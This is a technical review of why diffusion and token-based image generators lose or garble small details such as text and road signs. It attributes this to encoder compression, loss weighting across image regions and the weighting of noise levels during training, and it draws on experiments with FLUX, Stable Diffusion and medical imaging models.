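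Zhang and colleagues tested legibility on about 3,000 pieces of real documents, with English letters about 10 pixels in size. A score of 1 means a text-recognition program read the same characters before and after compression. Among conventional encoders with 16-pixel cells, the one with 16 channels scored 0.15, those with 32 scored between 0.35 and 0.78, and those with 128 scored about 0.96. *SeFi-Image* (2026) reports that FLUX.2's encoder has 32 channels for each 8-pixel cell, twice as many as FLUX.1's. Four of these cells make up one 16-pixel cell with 128 channels, which places FLUX.2 in the last group.

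Training and network design matter as well as capacity, since five encoders with the same 8-pixel cells and 16 channels scored from 0.80 to 0.95. The evidence on training data is mixed. Wu and colleagues added 230,000 text-rich pictures to the training set of a small discrete encoder, and the share of readable words rose only from 26.0% to 27.5%. Zhang and colleagues credit much of their success to training on documents and artificially rendered letters as small as 5 pixels, but they trained on billions of pictures and also changed the network. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) also describes training the encoder on a large collection of text-rich pictures.

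More detail per cell can make the generator's task harder. In *RoAR-VAE*, Yue, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator with several encoders for 32,000 steps each. They scored the results on GenEval, which checks whether the requested objects appear with the right number, color and position. FLUX.1's encoder reproduces pictures far more accurately than VA-VAE, yet the generator scored 57.4 with VA-VAE and 51.8 with FLUX.1's.

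*i1* (2026) compared VA-VAE with the encoders of FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image inside a text-to-image model and found that VA-VAE did much worse on long text. VA-VAE also visibly distorted letters when used on its own to compress and restore pictures of text. A developer who chose an encoder by its GenEval score could therefore end up with a model that arranges a street well but garbles the shop names. The trade-off is easing, since the *RoAR-VAE* encoder beat both FLUX.1's encoder and VA-VAE on pixel accuracy and GenEval.

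### Further shrinking inside older denoisers

The denoiser in older generators shrinks the grid again. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use a U-Net, a network that reduces the grid in stages to a coarse summary and then enlarges it. The prompt enters through attention layers at several of these stages.

In *SOEDiff*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024) traced how this affects a small object. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a latent of 64 by 64 cells, which the U-Net reduces to 8 by 8 at its middle. An object 64 pixels wide, four times the width of the no-entry sign, then occupies a single position. The sign would fill a sixteenth of that position's area, so the words "no-entry sign" would have to act on a position that mostly describes the wall and pavement around it.

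When asked to paint a small object into a marked area, such models sometimes left it out, gave it the wrong color or shape, or distorted it, for example by drawing a cat without a face. The researchers also blame the training data, since some developers remove small objects from it. As a remedy, they fine-tuned the model to match the output of a second copy that received an enlarged crop around the object, where it covers more cells. This improved the match between picture and prompt, but they retrained the encoder and decoder at the same time, so the result does not isolate the effect of the attention maps.

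Most newer denoisers are transformers that keep the same grid of token cells from the first layer to the last, so the no-entry sign keeps its one cell throughout.

### Sharp parts or a correct layout

Some recent generators replace the usual encoder with a network that was not designed to reproduce images. One such network, DINOv2, learned general-purpose features from unlabeled photographs, and these features work well for identifying objects. It produces 768 numbers for each 16-by-16-pixel cell, as many as the raw pixels contain. But when Zhang and colleagues tested an existing system that uses a decoder to turn DINOv2's features back into pixels, it scored 0.04 on their document test, meaning almost none of the text survived.

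Plocher and colleagues trained four versions of one type of generator, one each on raw pixels, Stable Diffusion latents, DINOv2 features, and features from MAE, a vision network that learned by filling in hidden parts of images. All four versions divided 256-by-256-pixel images into 256 cells and trained for the same number of steps.

The DINOv2 model learned fastest and drew sharp, natural-looking parts, but it sometimes merged separate objects. In pictures with two animals, the bodies could become one while the fur and species still looked right. The pixel model kept the category and rough layout but lost fine detail. It was still improving when training stopped, so some of its blur may come from too little training.

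The pixel model has no encoder to discard anything, yet its fine detail was still poor. MAE features reproduced pictures much more accurately than DINOv2 features did, but the generator trained on MAE features made clearly worse pictures. Plocher and colleagues conclude that reproduction quality sets an upper limit on a generator's performance but does not predict it.

### Wrong counts of large objects

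Compression explains garbled small text, smeared symbols and altered small faces, but not why a model draws four bananas when the prompt asked for three. A large banana covers hundreds of latent cells, so a photograph of three bananas would still show all three after encoding and decoding.

The *InsightTok* generators support this distinction. The new encoder raised the score for written paragraphs by 16 points but raised the GenEval score, which includes counting, only from 0.81 to 0.82. Encoders can affect GenEval scores by making their latents easier or harder for a generator to learn from, as the comparison of FLUX.1 and VA-VAE showed. But in that comparison, the encoder that lost more detail gave the better GenEval score, the opposite of what would be expected if lost detail caused the wrong counts.

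## Why the training loss gives small objects little weight

Even if the image encoder preserves a small object perfectly, the generator may not learn to draw it. The denoiser learns only from its errors, and the standard loss averages their squares equally over every cell of the grid. An object's weight in that average is therefore the fraction of the picture it covers.

### An object's share of the loss

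Let f now be the fraction of the grid that an object covers, not the width of a cell as in the last section. In a grid of N cells, each cell has a weight of 1/N in the training loss, so the object's fN cells together have a weight of f. The no-entry sign covers one of 4,096 token cells, so its weight is 0.024%. The sky in the same picture has a weight of about a third.

A cell that is hard to predict adds more to the loss than its weight suggests, but its contribution is still small. Suppose a denoiser always estimates brick wall where the sign belongs, and its error in that cell is ten times the average. The loss for the picture is then about 0.2% higher (9/4,096) than with an average error there. A slightly better estimate of the asphalt would offset the increase.

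The same imbalance appears in models of traffic scenes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) reports that the background dominates a uniform loss, so models that generate driving video do well on routine driving but handle the behavior of safety-relevant road users poorly. *Text2Traffic* (2025) gives the same explanation for failed edits to small parts of traffic images.

The obvious remedy is to multiply the error in the object's cells by a weight W and leave the other cells at 1. The object's cells then carry W·fN and the rest carry (1−f)N. Dividing the first by the total gives the object's new share s:

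s = Wf / (Wf + 1 − f)

Solving for W gives the weight that a chosen share requires:

W = s(1−f) / [f(1−s)]

For the no-entry sign, a 1% share requires a weight of about 41, and a 10% share requires about 455.

Token-by-token generators average in the same way. Their usual loss is

L = −(1/n) · Σ log p(z_i | z_1, …, z_{i−1}, c)

where every code z_i counts the same. With 16-pixel cells, the sign is again one position in 4,096. *Efficient Training with Foresight* (2026) points out that this standard training ignores how much each code matters to the meaning of the picture, so a large part of the computation goes to patches that hold little information. The loss is also blind to what a wrong code looks like. As *IAR2* (2025) notes, it penalizes all incorrect codes equally, so a code for a slightly darker no-entry sign costs as much as a code for brick.

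Uniform averaging can still give fine detail a lot of weight. Some token models generate an image as a series of finer and finer grids, and the finest grids hold most of the codes. *HMAR* (2025) found that these grids dominated the total loss of such a model, although people often cannot see the details they add. Giving every grid the same total weight improved the model's FID from 3.89 to 3.64. (FID measures the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones, and lower is better.) Brick texture that covers a whole facade gets plenty of weight under uniform averaging, but a small, isolated detail gets little.

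### Why the weights should not matter in theory

A serious objection to blaming the loss is that, in theory, any set of positive loss weights leads to the same ideal network, which reproduces every detail.

For a single cell, let X be everything the network receives (the noisy image, the noise level, the prompt and the cell's position), and let V be the correct velocity. Many clean images could lie under the same noise, so one X can go with many values of V. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is their average, E[V | X]. Multiplying the error by a positive weight w(X) doesn't change the best estimate, because for a given X it scales the error of every estimate by the same factor. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Planning and Rendering in Concert* for a loss with extra weight on regions that contain text.

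A generator that followed these ideal estimates from noise to image would reproduce the distribution of its training latents. No-entry signs would be as common and as clear as in the compressed originals, even though they account for 0.024% of the loss. This small share can do harm only because real networks have limited capacity, data and training time.

Chen and colleagues also have a short proof for limited capacity. Let A be the error inside the text regions and B the error everywhere else. Network 1 is the best that a given design can reach with text weight γ₁, and network 2 is the best with a larger weight γ₂. Each is at least as good as the other under its own weight:

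B₁ + γ₁A₁ ≤ B₂ + γ₁A₂

B₂ + γ₂A₂ ≤ B₁ + γ₂A₁

Adding the two lines cancels B₁ and B₂ and leaves A₂ ≤ A₁. A larger weight on text therefore never increases the best network's text error. When the network cannot fit everything, any reduction in text error comes with a higher error on the rest of the picture.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that long enough training on the ordinary loss can sometimes make up for the lack of loss weighting. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) likewise treats the benefit of weighting as an effect of early training in very large networks. But training can also stall. In *CAER*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study models that predict, as video, the results of a robot's actions. They show that ordinary training stops wherever the gradients from a small region and the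 background cancel out, even if the small region's error could still fall. Giving the region extra weight keeps the gradients from cancelling at that point.

The proof of the common optimum requires the weight to depend only on the network's input. Developers usually compute the weights from the clean training picture, which is not part of that input. If the input does not determine whether a cell will hold a sign, the best estimate under the weighted loss becomes E[wV | X] / E[w | X], which is shifted toward the heavily weighted cases.

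Suppose the noise level is high, the prompt does not mention a sign, and one street in ten has a sign in this cell. With a weight of 41 on signs, the average comes out as if 41 × 0.1 / (41 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 82% of streets had one. This is the share formula with a probability in place of an area. A model trained this way would tend to add unrequested signs. The distortion disappears once the noise is low enough for the sign to be visible, and it never arises if the network receives the sign's position as an input.

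### A test on tiny objects in aerial pictures

Jeong and colleagues supplied the object positions in their *TOGBench* experiments, so the experiments are a fairly clean test of whether a small share of the loss does damage. The 500 scenes contain 4,459 objects in seven classes, including airplanes, bridges, vehicles and people. About 77% of the objects are less than 16 pixels across, the width of a token cell, and 13% are less than 8.

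The generator is FLUX.1-dev with a small added network that reads a layout, a map showing each requested object as a filled box in the color of its class. Jeong and colleagues froze FLUX.1-dev and trained only the added network's 14.5 million parameters, for 9,000 steps.

To score the results, three object detectors examine both the generated pictures and the real photographs. They record how often an object turns up where the layout puts it, how well its outline overlaps the requested box, how often its class is right, and how often its size is off by more than 30%. Each measure yields a deficit d, the shortfall relative to real photographs. For the first three, d = (R − G)/R, where R is the result on the real photographs and G the result on the generated ones. The detectability of a class is

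D = 100 · (1 − √[(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄²)/4])

and the overall score combines the seven classes in the same way. A score of 100 means that the objects are as easy to detect as real ones. Squaring the deficits stops a good result on one measure from hiding a bad one. A deficit of 0.4 on one measure and none on the other three gives 80, while a plain average would give 90. As a check, Jeong and colleagues erased objects from real photographs and filled the gaps with background. At the strongest setting, detectability fell to 55, so the score does respond to omissions.

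The paper attributes the layout's weak influence to three causes. The first is that the boxes cover only about 1.5% of the grid, so they get only about 1.5% of the loss's weight. The baseline generator's error was higher inside the boxes than outside at every noise level, and the gap grew with the noise. That gap alone does not prove a training failure, because even a perfect denoiser makes larger errors where the content is hard to guess, and the appearance of a ship under heavy noise is harder to guess than that of open water.

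Second, the picture's cells put only 6.6% of their attention on the layout and 72% on one another, although the picture and the layout have the same number of cells, 2,500 each. Third, an object smaller than a token cell shares that cell with its surroundings, so the layout's signal for it mixes object and background.

The fix for the first problem was to retrain the added network with a weight of 3 on every cell that a box touches, which raised the boxes' share of the loss to 4.2%.

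The remedy for the other two needs no training. In attention, each cell scores every element it can draw on, takes the exponential of each score, and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Since exp(a + log g) = g · exp(a), adding log g to one score multiplies the odds of drawing on that element rather than the others by g. Jeong and colleagues applied a gain g in this way to all layout cells. By this formula, a gain of 1.5 should raise the layout's share of attention from 6.6% to 9.5%, and they measured 9.3%. They also applied a second gain to the layout cells that contain an object less than 16 pixels long, typically under 1% of the cells.

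The table shows results averaged over five random seeds. The presence deficit reflects omitted objects, and the class deficit reflects objects of the wrong kind.

| Method | Detectability | Presence deficit | Class deficit | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.2 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 1× |
| Double resolution | 75.4 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 4.9× |
| Attention gains | 80.1 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 1× |
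| Weight of 3 on boxes | 81.1 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 1× |
| Weight and attention gains | 85.3 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1× |

Generating an image at double resolution and then shrinking it makes many objects larger than a token cell during generation, but this added only 3.2 points and made the objects look less realistic. The weighted loss and the attention gains left the objects looking about as realistic as before, and the weighted loss alone barely changed two common whole-image scores.

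### What the test says about the cause

The weight was the only planned difference between the weighted and unweighted training runs, so the small share of the loss caused some of the omissions in this setup. The gain in detectability is also larger than chance variation between runs. Jeong and colleagues trained the network three times with each of four weights. Mean detectability was 70.6 without extra weight, 74.9 with a weight of 1.5, 80.9 with 3 and 79.5 with 10. The unweighted runs varied most, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

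The boxes' small share of the loss was only part of the cause. Raising the weight to 10 tripled their share again, to 12.8%, but did not help further. The attention gains added 8.0 points, almost as much as the 9.0 from the weighted loss, without changing anything the network had learned. The baseline must therefore already have been able to draw many of the objects it left out, but the layout had too little influence on its output. Together the two remedies added 13.2 points, so their effects partly overlap.

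Small size was not the whole cause either. The baseline scored highest on vehicles (90.8), although they are the smallest class, with a median size of 10 pixels. It scored by far the lowest on bridges (36.5). Both remedies together raised the bridge score to 75.1, which accounts for most of the overall gain. Without bridges, the scoring formula gives about 85 for the baseline and 88 for the combination. Vehicles are also the most common objects in the benchmark. If the training images have the same mix, the network was trained on more examples of vehicles than of other classes, which would fit the argument about limited data.

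Jeong and colleagues tested one generator on one kind of picture and have not yet compared their scores with human judgments. They also did not test whether training much longer without extra weight would close the gap, as the theory suggests it might.

The known box positions matter most for the street scene. Extra weight did not lead the network to scatter objects elsewhere because the layout told it where each object belonged. Detections outside the requested positions went from 10.1 per picture to 9.2, a change within the variation between seeds. Someone who types "a street with a no-entry sign" supplies no box, so the same weight could have side effects that this experiment could not detect.

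### Extra weight for text, faces and tumors

Developers have long given some image regions extra weight in the loss. *Make-A-Scene* (2022), an early token-based generator, used losses that favored faces and prominent objects. Text now often gets extra weight too. *SkyReels-Text* (2025), a method for editing posters, multiplies the error in text regions by 6, because text typically covers less than 10% of a picture. At exactly 10% coverage, this weight raises text's share of the loss from 10% to 40%. *UniGlyph* (2025) decodes the network's estimate back into pixels and adds a penalty for errors in the letters.

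Chen and colleagues report the most striking gain from a small weight. On a test of text in generated images, a weight of 1.2 on text regions raised accuracy from 48.3% to 69.9%, and larger weights improved it less. For text that covers a tenth of the picture, a weight of 1.2 raises its share of the loss only from 10% to 11.8%. That shift seems too small to explain the whole gain, and repeated training runs like those of Jeong and colleagues would show how much of it is chance. Weighting also helped with two other generators that Chen and colleagues tested, so it probably does improve results.

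Video models of people give extra weight to faces. *DualCast* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generates advertisements in which a digital presenter shows a product. It sets the weight to 2 for the product and the face, 3 where they overlap, and 0.5 for the background.

Other rules set the weight by size. *DualDiff* (2025), a generator of driving scenes, gives smaller objects more weight, up to a limit of 2. *DreamLite* (2026), a compact model for creating and editing images, weights each edit by log₂(x) + 1, where x is the image's area divided by the edit's area. The logarithm is meant to keep training stable while still accounting for small edits.

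If these rules covered road signs, the no-entry sign would still make up only 0.05% of the loss with *DualDiff*'s weight, 0.15% with *SkyReels-Text*'s, and about 0.3% with *DreamLite*'s weight of 13.

Medical image models use some of the largest loss weights and show the clearest side effects. *NV-Generate-Body* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) generates three-dimensional maps of the organs and tumors in CT scans, which other software can use for training. It gives lung tumors a base weight of 150, and the smallest tumors receive nearly all of it. Of the scans that should have contained a small lung tumor, 54% had one in an earlier version of the model and 82% had one in the new version, though Zhao and colleagues also changed the network and the training data.

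Zhao and colleagues used a weight of only 2 for liver tumors, and the model drew the requested small tumor in just 42% of cases. They think the liver's much larger contribution to the training signal drowns out the tumor's. Leaving out the tumor is a serious error, but the image still looks plausible because a liver without a tumor is normal anatomy.

A heavy weight can also make an object too large. If only the tumor's core has a high weight, an error just outside its edge adds almost nothing to the loss, and the model draws tumors that are too big. The weighted average from the theory would also make tumors too large, because cells near the edge are uncertain and get a high weight only when they turn out to be tumor. Zhao and colleagues put three rings of decreasing weight around each tumor to correct this, but small colon tumors still came out at about 14 milliliters when the target was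 6. A no-entry sign with a weight of 41 and no such rings might come out 20 pixels wide, which would be a much milder failure than a missing sign.

Kandinsky Lab (2026), in *Kandinsky S2V 1.0*, saw a different side effect in a model that animates a portrait to match recorded speech. With a fixed weight on the face, the model framed faces more and more tightly as training went on, because clips with large faces dominated that part of the loss. The lab switched to a weight that falls as the face grows:

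λ = 0.04 / (the face's share of the frame), kept between 0.15 and 2.5

A face that fills 4% of the frame gets a weight of 1. Every face below 1.6% of the frame gets the maximum weight, so the formula does not compensate for further decreases in size.

Concentrating the weight on a few cells also makes training noisier, because each step depends more on those cells. Fang and colleagues bound the extra variance by the average squared weight, after scaling the weights to average 1. Giving the no-entry sign 1% of the loss makes this bound about 1.4, while giving it 10% makes it about 42. At 10%, a developer would need far more training examples or much smaller steps to get a stable result.

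Finally, giving small regions more weight requires finding them first. Text and faces have good detectors, and Jiang and colleagues used two existing networks to outline the products and faces in each frame. Fang and colleagues argue that such outlines take a lot of computation for large video collections and contain the mistakes of the networks that made them. They instead run their model twice, with and without the robot's action, and give more weight to the cells where the two predictions differ. An image generator could in principle compare its estimates with and without the words "no-entry sign" in the caption, but this would work only if the model already responded to those words.

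## How noise levels divide training between layout and fine detail

The training loss averages over noise levels as well as over cells. Each training step applies one noise level to the whole picture, and the denoiser learns mostly layout when the noise is heavy and fine detail when it is light. How much training a small detail gets therefore depends on how often the noise levels that matter for it come up and how heavily the loss weights errors at those levels.

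### Why large shapes emerge first

Noise hides small things before large ones. Suppose a patch of n pixels differs from its surroundings by an amount a (its contrast), and a program mixes in noise at level σ with the flow-matching formula. In each pixel, the difference shrinks to (1−σ)a, while the noise has a standard deviation of σ. Someone who knows the patch's shape and place can average over its n pixels. The difference survives the averaging, but the random errors partly cancel, so their spread falls to σ/√n. The patch stands out when

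(1−σ) · a > σ/√n, which is the same as a√n > σ/(1−σ)

The right-hand side is the strength of the noise relative to the image. For a square patch, √n is the width in pixels. The no-entry sign is 16 pixels wide and a façade in the same street might be 512 pixels wide, so at equal contrast the sign emerges when the relative noise is 32 times lower.

The table applies the formula to some details from earlier sections, assuming a contrast of 1, which is half the distance from black to white when pixel values run from −1 to 1. At the threshold, where the signal equals the noise, noise alone would produce a false detection about one time in six. Requiring the signal to be three times the noise cuts this to about one in 740.

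| Detail | Pixels | σ where signal equals noise | σ where signal is three times noise | SNR at three times noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Façade, 512 × 512 | 262,144 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.00003 |
| No-entry sign, 16 × 16 | 256 | 0.941 | 0.842 | 0.035 |
| Minus sign, 10 × 2 | 20 | 0.817 | 0.598 | 0.45 |
| Decimal point, 3 × 3 | 9 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 1 |
| Bar that turns a "c" into an "e", 4 × 1 | 4 | 0.667 | 0.400 | 2.25 |

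Generation runs from σ = 1 down to 0, so it passes through these rows from top to bottom. The threshold describes only what the denoiser can infer from the noisy picture alone. At any noise level, the denoiser can also learn from the prompt that a sign belongs somewhere in the scene, but until the noise falls far enough, its best estimate is an average over all the places the sign could be, which looks like a very faint red haze.

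Developers of image generators use the same reasoning to set noise levels. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, considers a picture of one flat color. Doubling the picture's width and height halves the uncertainty about that color at any noise level, because it gives four times as many pixels to average. Larger pictures therefore need more noise to hide their layout. For 1024-by-1024 pictures, the developers multiplied the relative noise σ/(1−σ) by 3, in both training and generation.

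According to *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025), the logarithm of the relative noise follows a bell curve, and this shift moves its center from 0 to about 1.1. The share of training examples with σ below 0.5 then falls from 50% to 14%, and the share below 0.4, where the bar of the "e" becomes clear, falls from 34% to 7%. The shift makes sense for a façade, which covers more pixels in a larger picture. But if a decimal point is still three pixels wide, the shift only removes most of the training at the noise levels where it is visible.

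### How much of the scene is fixed by then

In *Same Seed, Different Picture?*, Duan, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the order in which three large image generators settle coarse and fine detail. At each of 50 steps, they split the model's current estimate of the finished picture into five bands from coarse to fine and compared each band with the same band of the final result. Before comparing, they subtracted the average over several seeds to isolate what the random starting noise had determined. They counted a band as half settled when the similarity reached 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match.

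In FLUX.1-dev, the two coarsest bands reached this point at σ = 0.987, and the next three followed at 0.973, 0.935 and 0.860. The finest band reached it even later in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (0.850) and Qwen-Image (0.820). A sign 16 pixels wide is half a cycle of a pattern that repeats 32 times across the picture, which puts it on the border between the two finest bands. Its outline should therefore settle around σ = 0.9 in FLUX.1-dev. The threshold formula gives a similar answer for latents, since the sign fills 64 numbers in the FLUX.1 grid, √64 is 8, and a relative noise of 8 corresponds to σ = 0.89. The agreement is partly luck because the contrast of 1 is a rough guess for a latent.

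Their measurements also support the square root in the formula. If a√n sets the threshold, the relative noise at which a band settles should grow as the square root of the band's variance. Across 146 measured points from four models, it grew as the variance to the power 0.44, compared with the predicted 0.5. Coarse bands carry 100 to 1,000 times as much variance per number as the finest band.

Duan and colleagues then tested which part of the starting noise fixes the composition. They split the noise into a coarse part, the averages of two-by-two blocks, and a fine remainder. When they replaced only the remainder, the early estimates barely changed, and their similarity to the original run stayed between 0.86 and 0.98. When they replaced the averages, the similarity fell to about zero.

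The walls, the kerb and any lamp post are mostly in place before the sign's cell contains usable evidence of a sign. The denoiser then has to fit the sign into a nearly finished street. If the early steps drew a bare wall at the corner, the later steps can plausibly fill it in with brick. Nobody has measured how many omissions happen this way, but this process would explain why the rest of the picture shows no trace of them.

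Fast generation makes the early stage harder to get right. FLUX.1-dev's usual four-step schedule covers everything above σ = 0.9 in a single step, and the resulting picture can show a different person from the 50-step version. Duan and colleagues started calibrated short schedules from the 50-step run's noisy picture at about that noise level, which reduced the final pictures' distance from the 50-step result by 25% to 52%. The remaining difference came from taking too few steps at lower noise.

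Spending too many steps at high noise also causes problems. According to *TIDE* (2026), FLUX.1's rule shifts its steps toward high noise as the number of cells grows, and at 4096 by 4096 pixels the shift is so strong that quality degrades severely. With *TIDE*'s figure in FLUX.1's formula, 49 steps of a 50-step run would stay above σ = 0.999, so the last step would have to produce nearly the whole picture.

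### Bits that nobody can see

Weighting the noise levels is another way to divide up training, and the argument for it comes from data compression. A generative model can compress pictures, and the more probable a picture is under the model, the shorter its code length, which is the number of bits needed to store it exactly. The bound that Ho and colleagues started from is an upper limit on code length, so training on the bound means training for short codes.

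*Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation* (Kingma and Gao, 2023) shows that this likelihood training weights the error in the noise estimate equally over the logarithm of the SNR, so the range from 1 to 100 counts as much as the range from 0.01 to 1.

Ho and colleagues calculated the code length of the CIFAR-10 model that made their best pictures, which are 32 pixels wide. It was 3.75 bits per color value. Of these, 1.78 bits described the picture to within a typical error of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the other 1.97 corrected the remaining error. More than half of the code length therefore went to differences too small to see.

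Ho and colleagues also trained a model on the full bound for comparison. It produced slightly shorter codes, at 3.70 bits per value, but much worse pictures, with an FID of 13.51 against 3.17 for the simple loss. They argue that the simple loss lets training focus on harder steps because it gives less weight to steps with very little noise.

This is a good reason to move training from pixels toward content, but it rests on an average error, which can be small even when the picture contains a serious mistake. Erasing a black decimal point of 3 by 3 pixels from white paper changes a 1024-by-1024 picture by a root-mean-square error of 255 · √(9/1,048,576) = 0.75, which is less than the 0.95 that counted as invisible. The CIFAR-10 model's error was invisible because it was spread thinly over the whole picture, whereas the error from the missing decimal point is concentrated in nine pixels and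 can change a dose by a factor of ten.

### Four ways to weight the noise levels

The simple loss counts every step equally. Choi, Lee and colleagues went further in *Perception Prioritized Training of Diffusion Models* (2022). They added noise to face photographs and measured how different the results looked at each noise level, then had a trained model reconstruct pictures from various levels. When the SNR was below 0.01, a reconstruction shared only coarse features such as the overall colors with its original. Between 0.01 and 1, it also shared recognizable content, and above 1 it was almost identical. They named these ranges the coarse, content and clean-up stages and proposed a weight, called P2, that shifts training away from clean-up:

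λ_t / (k + SNR)^γ

Here λ_t is the weight that the simple loss already implies at step t, k is 1, and γ is 0.5 or 1.

Hang, Gu and colleagues had a different reason for changing the weights, which they set out in *Efficient Diffusion Training via Min-SNR Weighting Strategy* (2023). They fine-tuned a model on a narrow range of noise levels and found that it improved at neighboring levels but often got worse at distant ones. One network has to serve all the levels, so training for one can undo training for another. For a network that estimates the clean image, the simple loss amounts to a weight equal to the SNR, which is enormous when there is little noise. Min-SNR caps it at a threshold γ:

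min(SNR, γ)

In terms of the noise error, the weight is 1 up to the threshold and γ/SNR beyond it.

Soft-Min-SNR replaces the sharp corner with a smooth curve, γ/(γ + SNR). Li, Dong and Airoldi (2026) derive this curve in *Soft-Min-SNR as a Smoothed KL* by adding the same extra noise to the model's prediction and to the true answer before comparing them. Differences much smaller than the extra noise then count very little. A high threshold γ means little extra noise and so a stricter comparison.

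The next table uses Kingma and Gao's formulas to put the weights on a common scale. Each entry is the weight on the noise error per unit of log-SNR, divided by the same method's weight at σ = 0.5, where image and noise are equally strong. The simple loss, P2 and the two Min-SNR rows are calculated for the widely used cosine schedule, and the last row is calculated for training that draws σ uniformly.

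| Method | σ = 0.9 (SNR 0.012) | σ = 0.5 (SNR 1) | σ = 0.1 (SNR 81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Simple loss | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 |
| P2, γ = 1 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Min-SNR, γ = 5 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.014 |
| Soft-Min-SNR, γ = 5 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.015 |
| Flow matching | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |

Likelihood training weights all noise levels equally, while the simple loss gives the most weight to the middle levels. P2 and both forms of Min-SNR give almost no weight to low noise levels. Flow matching favors high noise levels even before any shift for image size. Kingma and Gao prove that a loss whose weight only rises with the noise level, as it does in flow matching, is equivalent to likelihood training on images with random noise added. Getting a detail right therefore lowers the loss very little if the added noise would hide that detail.

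None of these weights changes the ideal network, for the reason given in the last section, so any benefit comes from how real networks fall short of it. P2 lowered FID on all five image datasets that Choi and colleagues tested, for example from 7.86 to 6.92 on faces and from 9.60 to 6.95 on birds. Hang and colleagues report that training converged 3.4 times faster than with earlier weights. In 2026, Li and colleagues found that on small pictures, their weight needed 10% to 21% fewer training updates than the simple loss to reach a series of early FID targets. That head start had disappeared halfway through training, and they found no consistent advantage at the end.

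### Tiny text in the clean-up stage

Choi and colleagues describe what the model learns above a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 as imperceptible. They used 256-by-256-pixel images of faces, dogs, birds, flowers and artworks, so a test with small print might have given a different result.

The detection thresholds roughly indicate which details are at risk. With the threshold set at three times the noise, the no-entry sign appears at an SNR of 0.035, well inside the content stage, and P2 with γ = 1 cuts its weight by only 3%. The cut is about a third for the minus sign and 69% for the bar of the "e". The decimal point sits exactly on the border of the clean-up stage and loses half its weight. Min-SNR with a threshold of 5 does not reduce the weight of any of the four. These figures hold for a generator that works on pixels. In a latent, a decimal point shares its cell's numbers with its surroundings,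 so its contrast is lower and it probably emerges later, further into the range that both methods suppress.

The weights could also affect how cleanly the model draws a detail after it has emerged. Choi and colleagues found that γ above 2 left visible noise in the images because the clean-up stage then had almost no weight. A little leftover noise is harmless in a sky, but it could close the gap in a small "c".

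The evidence on whether reducing the training weight at low noise causes errors in small details is indirect, because the three weighting studies evaluated their images mainly by FID, which is barely affected by errors that small. A direct test would train the same text-to-image model with and without the reduced weight and compare how many characters each version gets wrong in small print.

Some evidence suggests that the main problem does not lie at low noise. *TextGuider* (2025) steers a model's attention while it draws requested words. Steering only the first 10 of 100 steps beat AMO Sampler, an earlier method for improving text, and steering 50 to 75 steps made the text less accurate. On FLUX.1's usual schedule for 1024-by-1024 pictures, the first ten steps lower the noise only to about σ = 0.97, where no single small letter is detectable. Those steps can settle where each word goes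 and whether there is room for it. Jeong and colleagues also measured higher errors on tiny objects under heavy noise, which weakly supports the same conclusion.

*FreeText* (2026) points to the middle of the process. It strengthens the medium and fairly fine bands of a noisy picture of the requested letters, suppresses the coarsest and finest bands, and inserts the result into the text area during a short window of steps. This filter would damage the letter shapes if they were mainly in the finest band.

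*Fast Image Super-Resolution via Consistency Rectified Flow* (2026) compares ways of sampling noise levels when training a model for super-resolution, which adds detail to a small or blurry photograph. Concentrating on the middle levels produced pictures that scored well for looks but matched the true photograph less closely. A wider spread that leaned toward one end of the range gave a closer match. The weighting that produces the most plausible pictures may therefore not reproduce a source most accurately.

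The best weights may also depend on the task. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) uses image generators to choose the right caption for a picture by checking which caption lets the denoiser remove noise best. Weights learned for each noise level from a few examples favored early steps on some tasks and middle or late steps on others.

Training on heavy noise seems to have more effect on whether a word or sign appears in the image, and training on light noise on whether its strokes are correct. If so, reducing the low-noise weight would cause few omissions of things the size of a road sign, but more malformed letters and missing decimal points. This prediction rests on thresholds and scattered results, and comparing models trained with different low-noise weights could show that it is wrong.

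### Noise shaped like the pictures

Another option is to change the noise so that fine detail no longer disappears first. Standard noise is white, or equally strong at every scale, while pictures have less variance at fine scales. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (Randono, 2025) measured a set of small natural photographs and found that variance falls roughly with the cube of spatial frequency, so halving the size of a feature cuts its variance to about an eighth. If objects of every size had the same contrast, as the threshold formula assumes, variance would fall only with the square. The average fine texture is therefore fainter than the formula assumes, and a red and white road sign stands out more than most things its size.

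Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025) analyze this mismatch in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*. If C_i is the variance of the training pictures at frequency i, then the SNR of that frequency at step t is

SNR_t(i) = ᾱ_t · C_i / (1 − ᾱ_t)

C_i is tiny for fine detail, so white noise overwhelms it early and within a few steps. One argument is that this speed causes a separate problem. The standard method treats each backward step as a draw from a bell curve, which works only if the step is small compared with the signal. For fine detail the step is large, and the true distribution may have two peaks, such as one for a dark pixel and one for a light pixel, with nothing in between. On CIFAR-10, the mismatch with a bell curve was about 58 times greater at a high frequency than at a low one.

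Their alternative, EqualSNR, gives the noise at each frequency a variance proportional to C_i, so all scales disappear and return together. They trained models on 32-by-32 images with 46 to 50 white pixels scattered on black. The EqualSNR model drew the right number of dots, while the model with white noise drew too many. For real photographs, they trained a simple classifier to tell generated pictures from real ones using two summary numbers for the finest 5% of frequencies. It was right 62% of the time with the white-noise model and 52% with the EqualSNR model, where guessing would give 50%.

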